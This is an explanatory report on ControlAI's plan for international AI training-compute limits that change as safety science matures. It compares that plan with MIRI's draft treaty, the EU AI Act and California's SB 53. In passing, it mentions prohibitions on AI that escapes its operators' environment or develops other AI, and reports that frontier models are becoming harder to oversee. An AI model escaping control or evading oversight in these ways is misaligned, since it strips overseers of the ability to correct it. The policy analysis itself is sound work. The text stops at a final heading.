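# ControlAI's proposal for international limits on AI training compute that change as safety science matures

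## What ControlAI proposed

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. In October 2024 it published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Under the plan, an international body would set shared limits on the computing power used to train AI models and revise them over time, possibly raising them once the science of AI safety allows. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained the plan that month in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He stressed that the plan leaves most AI alone, including powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

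### Why limit compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. It is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures the speed of hardware such as a data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years.

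Regulators would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can list a model's abilities before it exists, and Miotti points out that developers keep discovering new ones up to a year after testing a model. A developer can, however, calculate how much compute a training run will take before it starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that the figure is easy to calculate and fairly hard to cheat on, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Lower error tends to come with greater capability.

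Compute is also physical. It requires expensive chips, which very few companies can make, and large buildings that draw a lot of power. Miotti compares it to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. He calls compute the best available proxy for intelligence, but still only a proxy, so the plan does not rely on it alone.

A rule based on compute can trigger duties for models above a threshold, or it can forbid training above that threshold, in which case it is a compute cap. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends the first use, treating a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Thresholds in the United States and the European Union have worked this way, triggering reports, capability tests and incident monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals relevant to an international AI agreement, labels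 the first kind "regulated" and the second "strict". The difference matters for revision because a regulator misses some information if a reporting threshold is too high, whereas a cap that is too high may let someone lawfully build the system it was meant to prevent.

### The 2023 papers

ControlAI's plan grew out of work from the year before. *Taking control* (2023) proposed two thresholds. Below the lower one, the "danger threshold", developers could proceed freely. Above it, they would need a review by a national or international regulator. Above the higher one, the "moratorium threshold", training would be illegal for everyone except the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks. MAGIC would be a secure laboratory where scientists from all the signatory states worked together on safety,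 and it would also certify the regulators.

MAGIC would set the initial thresholds and decide how to update them. One reason for updating them, according to *Taking control*, is that researchers keep finding algorithms and techniques that get more power out of the same compute. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable systems each year, so a regulator who wants to hold capability steady has to lower it. *Taking control* also mentions "other developments in AI progress", which could include reasons to raise the thresholds, but the reason it explains in detail supports lowering them.

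A companion document, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, put the moratorium into treaty language. It defines compute broadly to include the processing power used to train, validate, deploy and run AI, so it covers inference (running a finished model) as well as training. The draft has no exemption for MAGIC.

### Three phases and twenty years

*A Narrow Path* sets these ideas in a longer sequence, which ControlAI numbers from zero.

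- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately adopt the laws and institutions that stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states, or under the efforts of rogue developers.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Researchers build a science of intelligence and a metrology to go with it (metrology is the science of measurement), and engineers use both to develop "transformative AI under human control".

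Safety science matures in Phase 2, whose goal Miotti describes as transformative AI and explicitly not superintelligence. So even if the compute limits rise during that phase, nobody is meant to build superintelligence under the plan.

ControlAI expected superintelligence within three to 15 years, and its plan aimed to prevent it for 20. Gus Docker, the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast, asked Miotti why the plan did not say five years or 50. Miotti's main answer was that the number is a "forcing function". He said policy proposals tend to be vague, and a definite figure lets planners go through their measures and ask whether, with all of them in place, they would really expect superintelligence to stay unbuilt for that long. He compared this to checking a mathematical proof. He also said that governments are slow, agreements take longer than anyone plans for, and new scientific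 foundations take time. He thought people who know how long institutions take to build would mostly call 20 years too short.

Neither reason is an estimate of when safety science will be ready. Docker suggested that, in principle, the world should hold off for as long as it takes to solve the problem, and that 20 years is a figure for people to rally around. Miotti agreed. On that reading, the ban would not expire automatically after 20 years.

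### How the international limits would work

ControlAI's plan gives international oversight to an International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. As Miotti describes it, the Commission would track the world's stock of compute and check that each member state runs its own licensing system and enforces the plan's safety conditions. States would also monitor one another.

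The plan limits the total computing speed of any one data centre as well as the compute used in training runs. If it limited only training runs, a company or state with an enormous data centre could break the rule within weeks. Miotti borrows the term "breakout time" from nuclear arms control for how long a cheat would need to get from a lawful position to a forbidden result. If data centres are kept small, a cheat has to smuggle in more chips or wait for years, giving other states time to notice.

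*How to Catch a GPU* gives figures for both tiers under Miotti's name. The upper tier prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP and data centres above 10^19 FLOP/s, and the lower tier regulates them starting at 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing a training total by a data centre's speed gives the time the training run would take with the hardware fully used.

| Data centre speed | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
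| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^8 seconds, about 3 years | 10^10 seconds, about 317 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^6 seconds, about 12 days | 10^8 seconds, about 3 years |

The largest lawful data centre would thus need about three years to reach the cap, and longer in practice, because real hardware never runs at full speed for that long. If a cheat linked ten such data centres and they worked together perfectly, they would need about four months. Miotti replies that training across distant sites is inefficient because data moves between them too slowly, though he accepts that states would still have to detect and punish attempts.

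Under the plan, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) could exceed the compute limits on private companies. It inherits MAGIC's role as the shared laboratory. GUARD would work under national-security levels of protection, and member states would share the benefits of whatever it had proved safe. Some results might go only to member governments. A separate body, the Commission, would oversee the wider regime. That seems an improvement on the 2023 design, in which MAGIC set the limit for everyone else but was exempt from it.

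Exempting GUARD from the cap may be unwise. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, and this is as true of an international laboratory as of a company. States will want to cross the cap for their own projects if it is low enough to cross without harm, and GUARD should not cross it either if doing so might be disastrous. Miotti defends GUARD mainly by arguing that without a joint project, states would drift back into competition and one of them might cross the cap by accident or on purpose. That is a fair argument for a joint project, but it does not show that the project can do dangerous research safely, so the proposal's safety depends a good deal on GUARD having a limit of its own.

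The plan also has a safeguard in case compute stops being a good guide to a system's capabilities. Testers would give AI systems the same tasks as human remote workers. A system that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute had gone into it. Miotti wants the test to catch an algorithmic breakthrough that produces a much more general intelligence on modest hardware.

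ControlAI's published summary of *A Narrow Path* doesn't specify what test or evidence would justify raising a limit, but Miotti's account of Phase 2 suggests the reasoning. He argues that if scientists could identify the level of intelligence at which a system becomes superintelligent, governments could set a limit below that level, using a safety factor as bridge designers do. Nobody can measure intelligence that way yet, so a compute limit serves as a substitute. It seems to follow that better measurement would raise the limit if the danger turned out to be further off than the cap assumed, and lower it if the danger was closer. However, this is an inference from what Miotti says about engineering, and it falls well short of a procedure that a Commission could apply.

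### The national licences

ControlAI worked out the domestic half of its proposal in more detail in briefs for governments. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for any country, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) adapts the scheme for the United States, where a panel of commissioners from both parties would run the agency and fees from the companies it regulates might fund it. Both briefs propose the same three licences.

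A developer would need a *training licence* for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Cloud providers and data centres would need a *compute licence* above 10^17 FLOP/s, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, performs around 10^15 FLOP/s, so about a hundred of them would reach this threshold. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an *application licence*, which is meant to identify modifications that make the model more capable. Approval would be automatic if there was no significant gain in capability.

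Under the first two licences, a data centre just below the compute limit would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, about three years, to train a model that required a training licence. Anyone who wanted to train such a model in a reasonable time would have to use a larger data centre, whose operator would already be known to the regulator and obliged to know its customers.

Alongside the licences stand four prohibitions, which would hold at any level of compute:

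- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.
- "Unbounded" AI, meaning a system whose developer cannot make a safety case, a well-supported argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities.
- AI that can escape the environment its operators have set for it.
- AI that improves or develops other AI.

The last of these has drawn the most practical objections. ControlAI tried to narrow it to "found systems", which are AIs that emerge from mathematical optimisation rather than being written by hand. Miotti wants to prevent cases such as GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. When ControlAI posted the summary of *A Narrow Path* online, it told one critic that the definition left most software unaffected. Another reader replied that it would still cover nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT. Both are right, because the rule would leave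 ordinary programming unaffected but heavily affect the companies that build large models.

An AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and could order models to be shut down. A Scientific Advisory Group would keep the Board informed about new capabilities, risks and safety measures. ControlAI presents this arrangement as a way to keep the regulator flexible, but does not state in either brief what evidence should lead the Board to raise or lower a threshold.

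Neither brief contains the 10^27 FLOP cap. At the national level, the 10^25 FLOP threshold triggers duties, but a developer could in principle get a licence for a model of any size if it met the safety requirements and broke none of the four prohibitions. Progress in safety science would first help developers get licences by allowing them to make a convincing safety case, which would not require changing the threshold.

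The American version also puts the United States in the lead. It asks Washington to negotiate a deal under which other countries, including China, would accept American standards, impose equivalent rules at home and pay a share of the costs. ControlAI was writing for the Trump administration and evidently tailored its pitch to that audience. Still, a foreign government might feel quite differently about a limit that an American board can change than about one controlled by a shared Commission.

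### From limits to a ban

ControlAI's later campaign puts prohibition first. *Designing the DIP* explains the group's Direct Institutional Plan, which takes the case for prohibition to lawmakers and the public in many countries at once. The plan's goal is for countries to pass laws against developing superintelligence and for an international agreement to enforce them. ControlAI presents the document as an application of *A Narrow Path*, but it does not mention compute thresholds. The group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, also offers prohibition as the way to prevent extinction. In September 2026, Miotti (2026) urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act at once and not wait for "another warning shot".

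The change is mostly one of emphasis, since the 2025 briefs already combined a ban on superintelligence with thresholds that a board could adjust. A ban also needs something like these thresholds to work, because inspectors can count chips and estimate operations but cannot tell from a half-trained model whether it will be superintelligent. The Board or the Commission could move a compute limit as knowledge improved, but the campaign treats the ban as fixed for as long as nobody knows how to control superintelligence.

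## When a limit should rise or fall

A fixed compute limit can become too loose or too strict. As developers find better algorithms and data, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so the limit becomes looser than its designers intended and there is reason to lower it. There is reason to raise it if safety researchers learn to control stronger systems, because it then forbids models that the world could safely have. Both can happen at once, so an unchanged limit may not reflect how much has changed.

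### The arithmetic

Researchers combine compute and efficiency into one quantity, effective compute. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho defined it, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods eight times as efficient as those of the base year amounts to 8 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. If a regulator can decide how much effective compute is safe, the limit on actual compute follows by division:

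C(t) = E(t) / A(t)

Here C(t) is the training compute the rule permits at time t, E(t) is the effective compute judged safe, and A(t) is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year, when A = 1.

Suppose efficiency doubles every eight months and the limit starts at 10^25 FLOP. After two years, efficiency has doubled three times, so A = 8. If nobody has learned anything about safety by then, E is still 10^25, and the limit must fall to 10^25 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to hold capability constant.

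Now suppose that safety science has made ten times as much effective compute acceptable over the same two years. E is then 10^26, and the limit is 10^26 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit has risen by only a quarter, although developers can now use ten times as much effective compute. It rises only if E grows faster than A, so the Commission might have to lower the limit even after becoming much more permissive.

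The same division by A applies to the limit on data centres. Under the figures attributed to Miotti, the largest lawful data centre would need about three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP cap. With A = 8, it could reach the same effective compute in under five months. A body that lowered only the training cap would therefore lose most of its warning time.

### How fast efficiency grows

A halving time of eight months is close to a published estimate. Ho and others calculated in 2024, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

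Newer estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. It estimates the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At the frontier, better methods added about 0.297 units a year with compute held fixed. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. The plausible range for this factor is 1 to 50, because the estimated effect of compute differs greatly among the three families.

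Ho's best guess in 2026, which includes the later stages of training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, though one commenter on the post thought that was an overestimate. Catch-up is still the right thing to measure for a cap, because the worry is that developers will later be able to match a forbidden model while staying under the cap.

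The table applies these rates to a 10^25 FLOP limit over two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A after two years | Limit if E is unchanged | Limit if E rises tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8× (eight-month doubling) | 8 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 36 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 100 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 60× (MIRI, upper end) | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

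If a Commission assumed a doubling every eight months when the true rate was tenfold a year, its limit would be 12.5 times too high after two years. At any of the three faster rates, the limit would end up lower than it started even if safety science advanced tenfold.

A may not have a single value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Much of the apparent progress may have come from a few inventions that helped more as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured gains would have been far smaller without the growth in compute. A cap might therefore slow A by itself, which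 would give regulators less reason to keep lowering the cap.

That would help ControlAI's plan a great deal, but the evidence is thin. Ho notes that the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18. He also observes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data probably explains it. A cap on training runs would do little to stop people from improving their data.

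### How low a limit can go

A regulator cannot keep lowering the limit forever to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. An Nvidia H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year of continuous use. If the limit starts at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency doubles every eight months, it will take about five and a half years for the limit to fall to that level. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it will take about two and a half years. ControlAI wants its measures to hold for 20 years, much longer than either period.

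One reader of the summary that ControlAI posted online considered algorithmic progress the plan's main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does not easily stop people from improving algorithms. Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher who is much friendlier to caps, takes the same problem seriously in *The Closing Window* (2026). He writes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and concludes that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

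ControlAI's proposed ban on AI that develops other AI would stop models from searching for better algorithms at machine speed, but human researchers could continue the search. Unless their progress slows, a cap on training compute would provide years of delay, but probably not decades.

### Whether compute tracks capability

The argument for raising a limit has four premises: compute tracks capability, capability tracks danger, researchers can measure progress in safety, and the body in charge acts on that evidence rather than on pressure. If all four hold, the body can work out a higher E and permit more compute.

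Training compute tracks capability well within one family of models, but less well across families. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put its effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap of about one year's progress at the frontier. A limit set between the two models' compute totals would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5.

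Miotti concedes that compute is only a proxy. He says that without a "yardstick for intelligence", nobody can tell whether a system is at the level of a cat, a dog or a human. He cites the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 finding about how to divide compute between a model's size and its data. This finding brought large improvements from the same amount of compute.

Inference compute is a harder problem because people can add it after training. Reasoning models use it to work through a problem at length before they answer. On some benchmarks, this improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that a model trained below a threshold could therefore become as powerful as models above it, which "threatens to break"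 the whole approach. But he also thought a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute without substantial further research.

Several repairs are available, each at a price:

- **A lower threshold for reasoning models.** Ord suggests that a rule could cover ordinary models above 10^26 FLOP and also models above, say, 10^24 FLOP whose developers have trained them to benefit from heavy inference. A regulator would have to decide which models belong in that group.
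- **A combined measure.** *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight. However, a developer knows the training figure before the run, while users can change the inference figure at any time.
- **Monitoring by cloud providers.** *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) would have them report when inference on a model exceeds a threshold tied to its training compute. It accepts that this is more intrusive, because a provider has to learn what its customers are doing.
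- **Fuller accounting.** Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* would count every computation that could have affected an output, including data preparation. That ought to catch distillation, in which a small model learns cheaply from the outputs of a large one.

Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. When Docker asked whether inference scaling invalidated the regime, Miotti replied that it "challenges" the regime but doesn't invalidate it. That seems about right for the cap as a barrier, but it is too generous to the cap as a measure, because E(t) has no fixed meaning if users can raise a model's capability tenfold.

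### Whether capability tracks danger

Even a perfect measure of general capability would not show which capabilities are dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A regulator mainly worried about AI that speeds up AI research would care more about the software score, and would focus on the wrong model if it relied on the general index.

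To choose a limit, regulators need to know how much compute a dangerous capability requires. MIRI argues that they cannot work this out from scaling laws. The laws forecast a model's prediction error, which can't be used to predict what the model can do unless someone links it to a benchmark and shows that the benchmark reflects real-world ability. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore recommends a conservative limit that starts well below today's frontier and can be revised.

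MIRI adds, however, that solid predictions might become possible if a halt were under way and had stopped progress in algorithms and data. Researchers could estimate the formula's E much better while A stayed constant. This suggests that under ControlAI's plan, the first well-founded increase in the limit would come only after efficiency had levelled off.

### One layer among several

The usual reply to these objections is that nobody should rely on a compute threshold alone, and many experts agree. For the white paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 experts to take part in a survey in autumn 2024. Most of those invited were from the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements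 from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

On average, the experts were close to neutral on whether some thresholds should use training compute (0.28), and they disagreed about this statement more than any other. They agreed much more strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). Support for using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny averaged 0.68, but it was −0.17 among private-sector experts and 0.79 among everyone else. The experts also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which the researchers took to mean frequently updated.

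None of the reported statements on compute thresholds described an internationally enforced cap, so the survey is only indirect evidence about ControlAI's proposal. It counts against treating compute as enough on its own to judge risk, but does not settle whether a cap is worthwhile as a precaution when better measures are missing. The fieldwork also took place just as the first reasoning models appeared, so the answers may understate today's doubts about training compute.

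ControlAI's plan also includes licences, prohibitions and a test that compares AI with remote workers. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* came close to running that test in November 2026, when it gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. The result of any such test depends on which workers the regulator picks, because a specialist sets a higher bar than a casual contractor.

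A more serious weakness of this layer is that a regulator can compare a model with human workers only after the model is trained, whereas a cap applies before training begins. If creating the model is itself dangerous, the test comes too late for that model and can only help set the limit for the next one.

### What would count as maturity

*A Narrow Path* leaves the standard of evidence for an increase open, but three kinds of evidence would bear on it.

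Developers usually make a safety case for a single model. A case for raising an international limit would be harder to make, because it would have to cover every model anyone could train under the new limit and whatever users did to those models afterwards. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking (1.23) and that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). In August 2026, Barnett still described AI threat modelling as "nascent".

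**Successful predictions.** Miotti wants developers to know what a model will be able to do before they build it. This standard is the easiest to check because a developer could file a forecast with the Commission before training, and testers could score it afterwards. Forecasts of the general trend are already fairly accurate. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived. But a safe limit requires forecasts of particular capabilities, and Barnett writes that nobody knows before training what capabilities a system will have.

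The same work offers a method for early warning that a limit may need to be lowered. In simulations, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms 38% of the time when nothing had changed. An alarm would therefore be enough reason to start an inquiry, but the method is too unreliable to trigger a cut automatically.

For oversight to be reliable, operators would need to notice when a system misbehaves and be able to stop it, even when the system is better than they are at the task. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

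Safety science was not mature by these standards in late 2026, but E could still rise before there is a complete theory. Miotti compares the task to the history of measuring temperature, in which people started with how hot or cold water felt to the hand and worked towards reliable scales. A Commission could likewise accept partial progress and permit small increases in areas where predictions had repeatedly come true.

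### Evidence and pressure

A sound method would still depend on the people applying it. The experts in the Oxford survey gave their second-highest rating, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and the public to grow dependent on their products. A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that political feasibility had shaped existing legal thresholds more than safety analysis had, and the MIRI author who replied agreed.

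Pressure can also keep a limit too low. Officials would take the blame for a disaster and get little credit for a medical discovery that a larger model might have made possible. MIRI itself accepts that a threshold set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused.

A regulator can correct a limit that is too low more easily than one that is too high. If a limit is too low, the Commission can raise it the next year, and the world has lost some time. If it is too high, a developer may train a dangerous model before anyone notices, and lowering the limit will not remove that model. Barnett explains that training leaves many copies across many chips, that the weights of the leading open models fit into about a terabyte, and that no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a few. A regulator that took this seriously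 would demand much stronger evidence to raise a limit than to lower it.

An agreement could also set the rules for changing limits before there is pressure to change them. David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, suggested that an international agreement should begin by pausing work towards superintelligence, and thought ControlAI's safety measures as good a starting point as any he had seen. States would acknowledge from the start that they might have to change course. If the science of intelligence went badly, they would tighten the pause to cover all major improvements in AI. If it went well, they would allow a single global body to develop superintelligence. ControlAI's plan permits no superintelligence even in its last phase, but agreeing in advance on when to tighten or loosen restrictions would also work for compute limits.

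Agreeing in advance on when the limit should rise or fall would make it harder for a company or government to claim scientific support for an increase it wants for other reasons. It would also reassure states that fear a temporary limit will become permanent. Wood does not say who would judge whether the science had gone well, or by what test. The agreement would have to specify both. For example, it could tie cuts to a published estimate of A, and increases to a run of correct forecasts scored by testers the developers do not pay.

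## How other proposals and laws revise their thresholds

Governments already use compute thresholds in law, and several groups besides ControlAI have proposed stricter ones. MIRI's *Summary* outlines a draft treaty from November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a halt in progress towards superintelligence. The proposal most similar to ControlAI's is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The scenario is built around a recommendation called Plan A, in which the two countries jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability over several years.

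| Scheme | Figure | What happens above it | Who may change it | What justifies a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties to notify, test and reduce risk | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | New technology, such as better algorithms or hardware |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | The state legislature, on yearly advice | New technology, research and accepted standards |
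| ControlAI's plan | 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP | Regulation, then a ban for everyone except GUARD | An international body | Progress in safety science, with no stated test |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring, then a ban on post-training, then a ban on all training | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Developments in AI and tests of new models |
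| AI Futures Project's Plan A | A moving ceiling on capability | No further scaling until the ceiling rises | The United States and China together | Confidence that people can control, and later trust, stronger systems |

### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Act allows developers to exceed this threshold, but they must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as how many businesses use it.

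Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. This is far quicker than passing a new law. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, does technical work on where to set the threshold, and in 2025 it published a study of training compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues.

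The EU AI Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of why its compute threshold might change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that once counted as high-impact may stop counting as newer models surpass it. The Commission could then raise the threshold to spare developers of ordinary models the paperwork, even if nobody had learned to make stronger models safe. That is reasonable for a threshold that only decides which models face extra requirements, but an international cap revised in the same way would rise as the industry trained more advanced models.

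In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and let the Commerce Department update the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California later used the same figure in SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency revise the threshold by regulation. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP.

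The states may not keep control of these figures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint from a frontier AI developer that would write the state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Congress or a federal agency would then presumably decide any changes to the figures.

### MIRI's low limits

Under MIRI's draft, developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to report the run, give inspectors supervised access to their data, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Nobody could train a model above 10^24 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which refines a model after its main training run. Without this limit, developers could keep improving the large models that already exist.

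*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs from 10^24 FLOP upward, a thousandth of ControlAI's 10^27 FLOP and a tenth of the level at which the EU asks for a notification. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would forbid anyone to train it again. They chose low numbers because it is uncertain what scale of training is dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms and data to make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable, "potentially much more", before any agreement takes effect.

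States would have to move clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. The largest cluster allowed outside them would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at full speed, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

A Coalition Technical Body would update the thresholds and could test new models in secret to see whether the limits still made sense. In an emergency, its Director-General could change a threshold alone for up to 30 days. Extending the change would require approval from an Executive Council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China and would act by unanimous consent. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions at any time. Fundamental changes would require a formal amendment, and the signatories would review the whole agreement every three years.

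The emergency power is much better suited to lowering limits than to raising them, because someone might finish a dangerous model during a month of looser limits.

If a state vetoes a cut to the compute limit while algorithms are improving, the limit becomes looser in practice even though the number stays the same. MIRI's draft reduces this problem by restricting research into methods that would greatly reduce the compute a powerful model needs. If those restrictions work, an unchanged threshold will permit roughly the same capability each year. ControlAI's plan has no such restriction on human researchers, so its Commission would need to lower the limit more often.

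### Other ways to move a limit

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require audits of developers' models, information security and management above a compute threshold. Its central condition, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, is that AI development pauses when AI safety institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable.

The conditional treaty therefore lets development continue until an institute objects, while a cap requires permission first. This difference matters most when nobody can tell whether the next model is safe. A cap still applies in that case, but the treaty stops development only if the institutes are willing to treat their own uncertainty as an unacceptable risk.

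The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed in 2024 to raise its line of 10^25 FLOP once models at that level are considered safe. This is the simplest link between safety and compute in any of these schemes, and it would give developers a reason to help prove that current models are safe. However, models trained with 10^25 FLOP will become more capable as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a 10^25 FLOP run will yield as much effective compute after two years as a 10^27 FLOP run does at the start. A finding that today's models are safe would therefore not cover later models trained with the same amount of compute, and it would be even weaker evidence about models above the line. A regulator using this rule would have to repeat the assessment often and raise the limit in small steps.

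A proposal on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, would raise thresholds on a fixed daily schedule. Companies could plan around the schedule and would have no large jump to lobby or wait for. But the limit would rise whether or not safety research had kept up, and better algorithms would increase what companies could do with the permitted compute. If the schedule doubled permitted compute each year while algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold, permitted effective compute would grow twelvefold. The rule makes sense only if its designers can predict the pace of safety research or if someone has the power to pause the increases.

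Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gives two example limits in *Keep the Future Human*: 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference. The first matches the cap in ControlAI's plan. The second roughly equals the combined speed of 100,000 H100s and directly addresses the problem of inference compute. It would also slow a loop that MIRI has studied, in which a model's inference generates high-quality data for training a better successor. It would be a fairly loose limit on hardware, because machines of that speed could reach the 10^27 FLOP training limit in about four months (10^7 seconds) if their owner switched them to training.

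### AI 2040's rising ceiling

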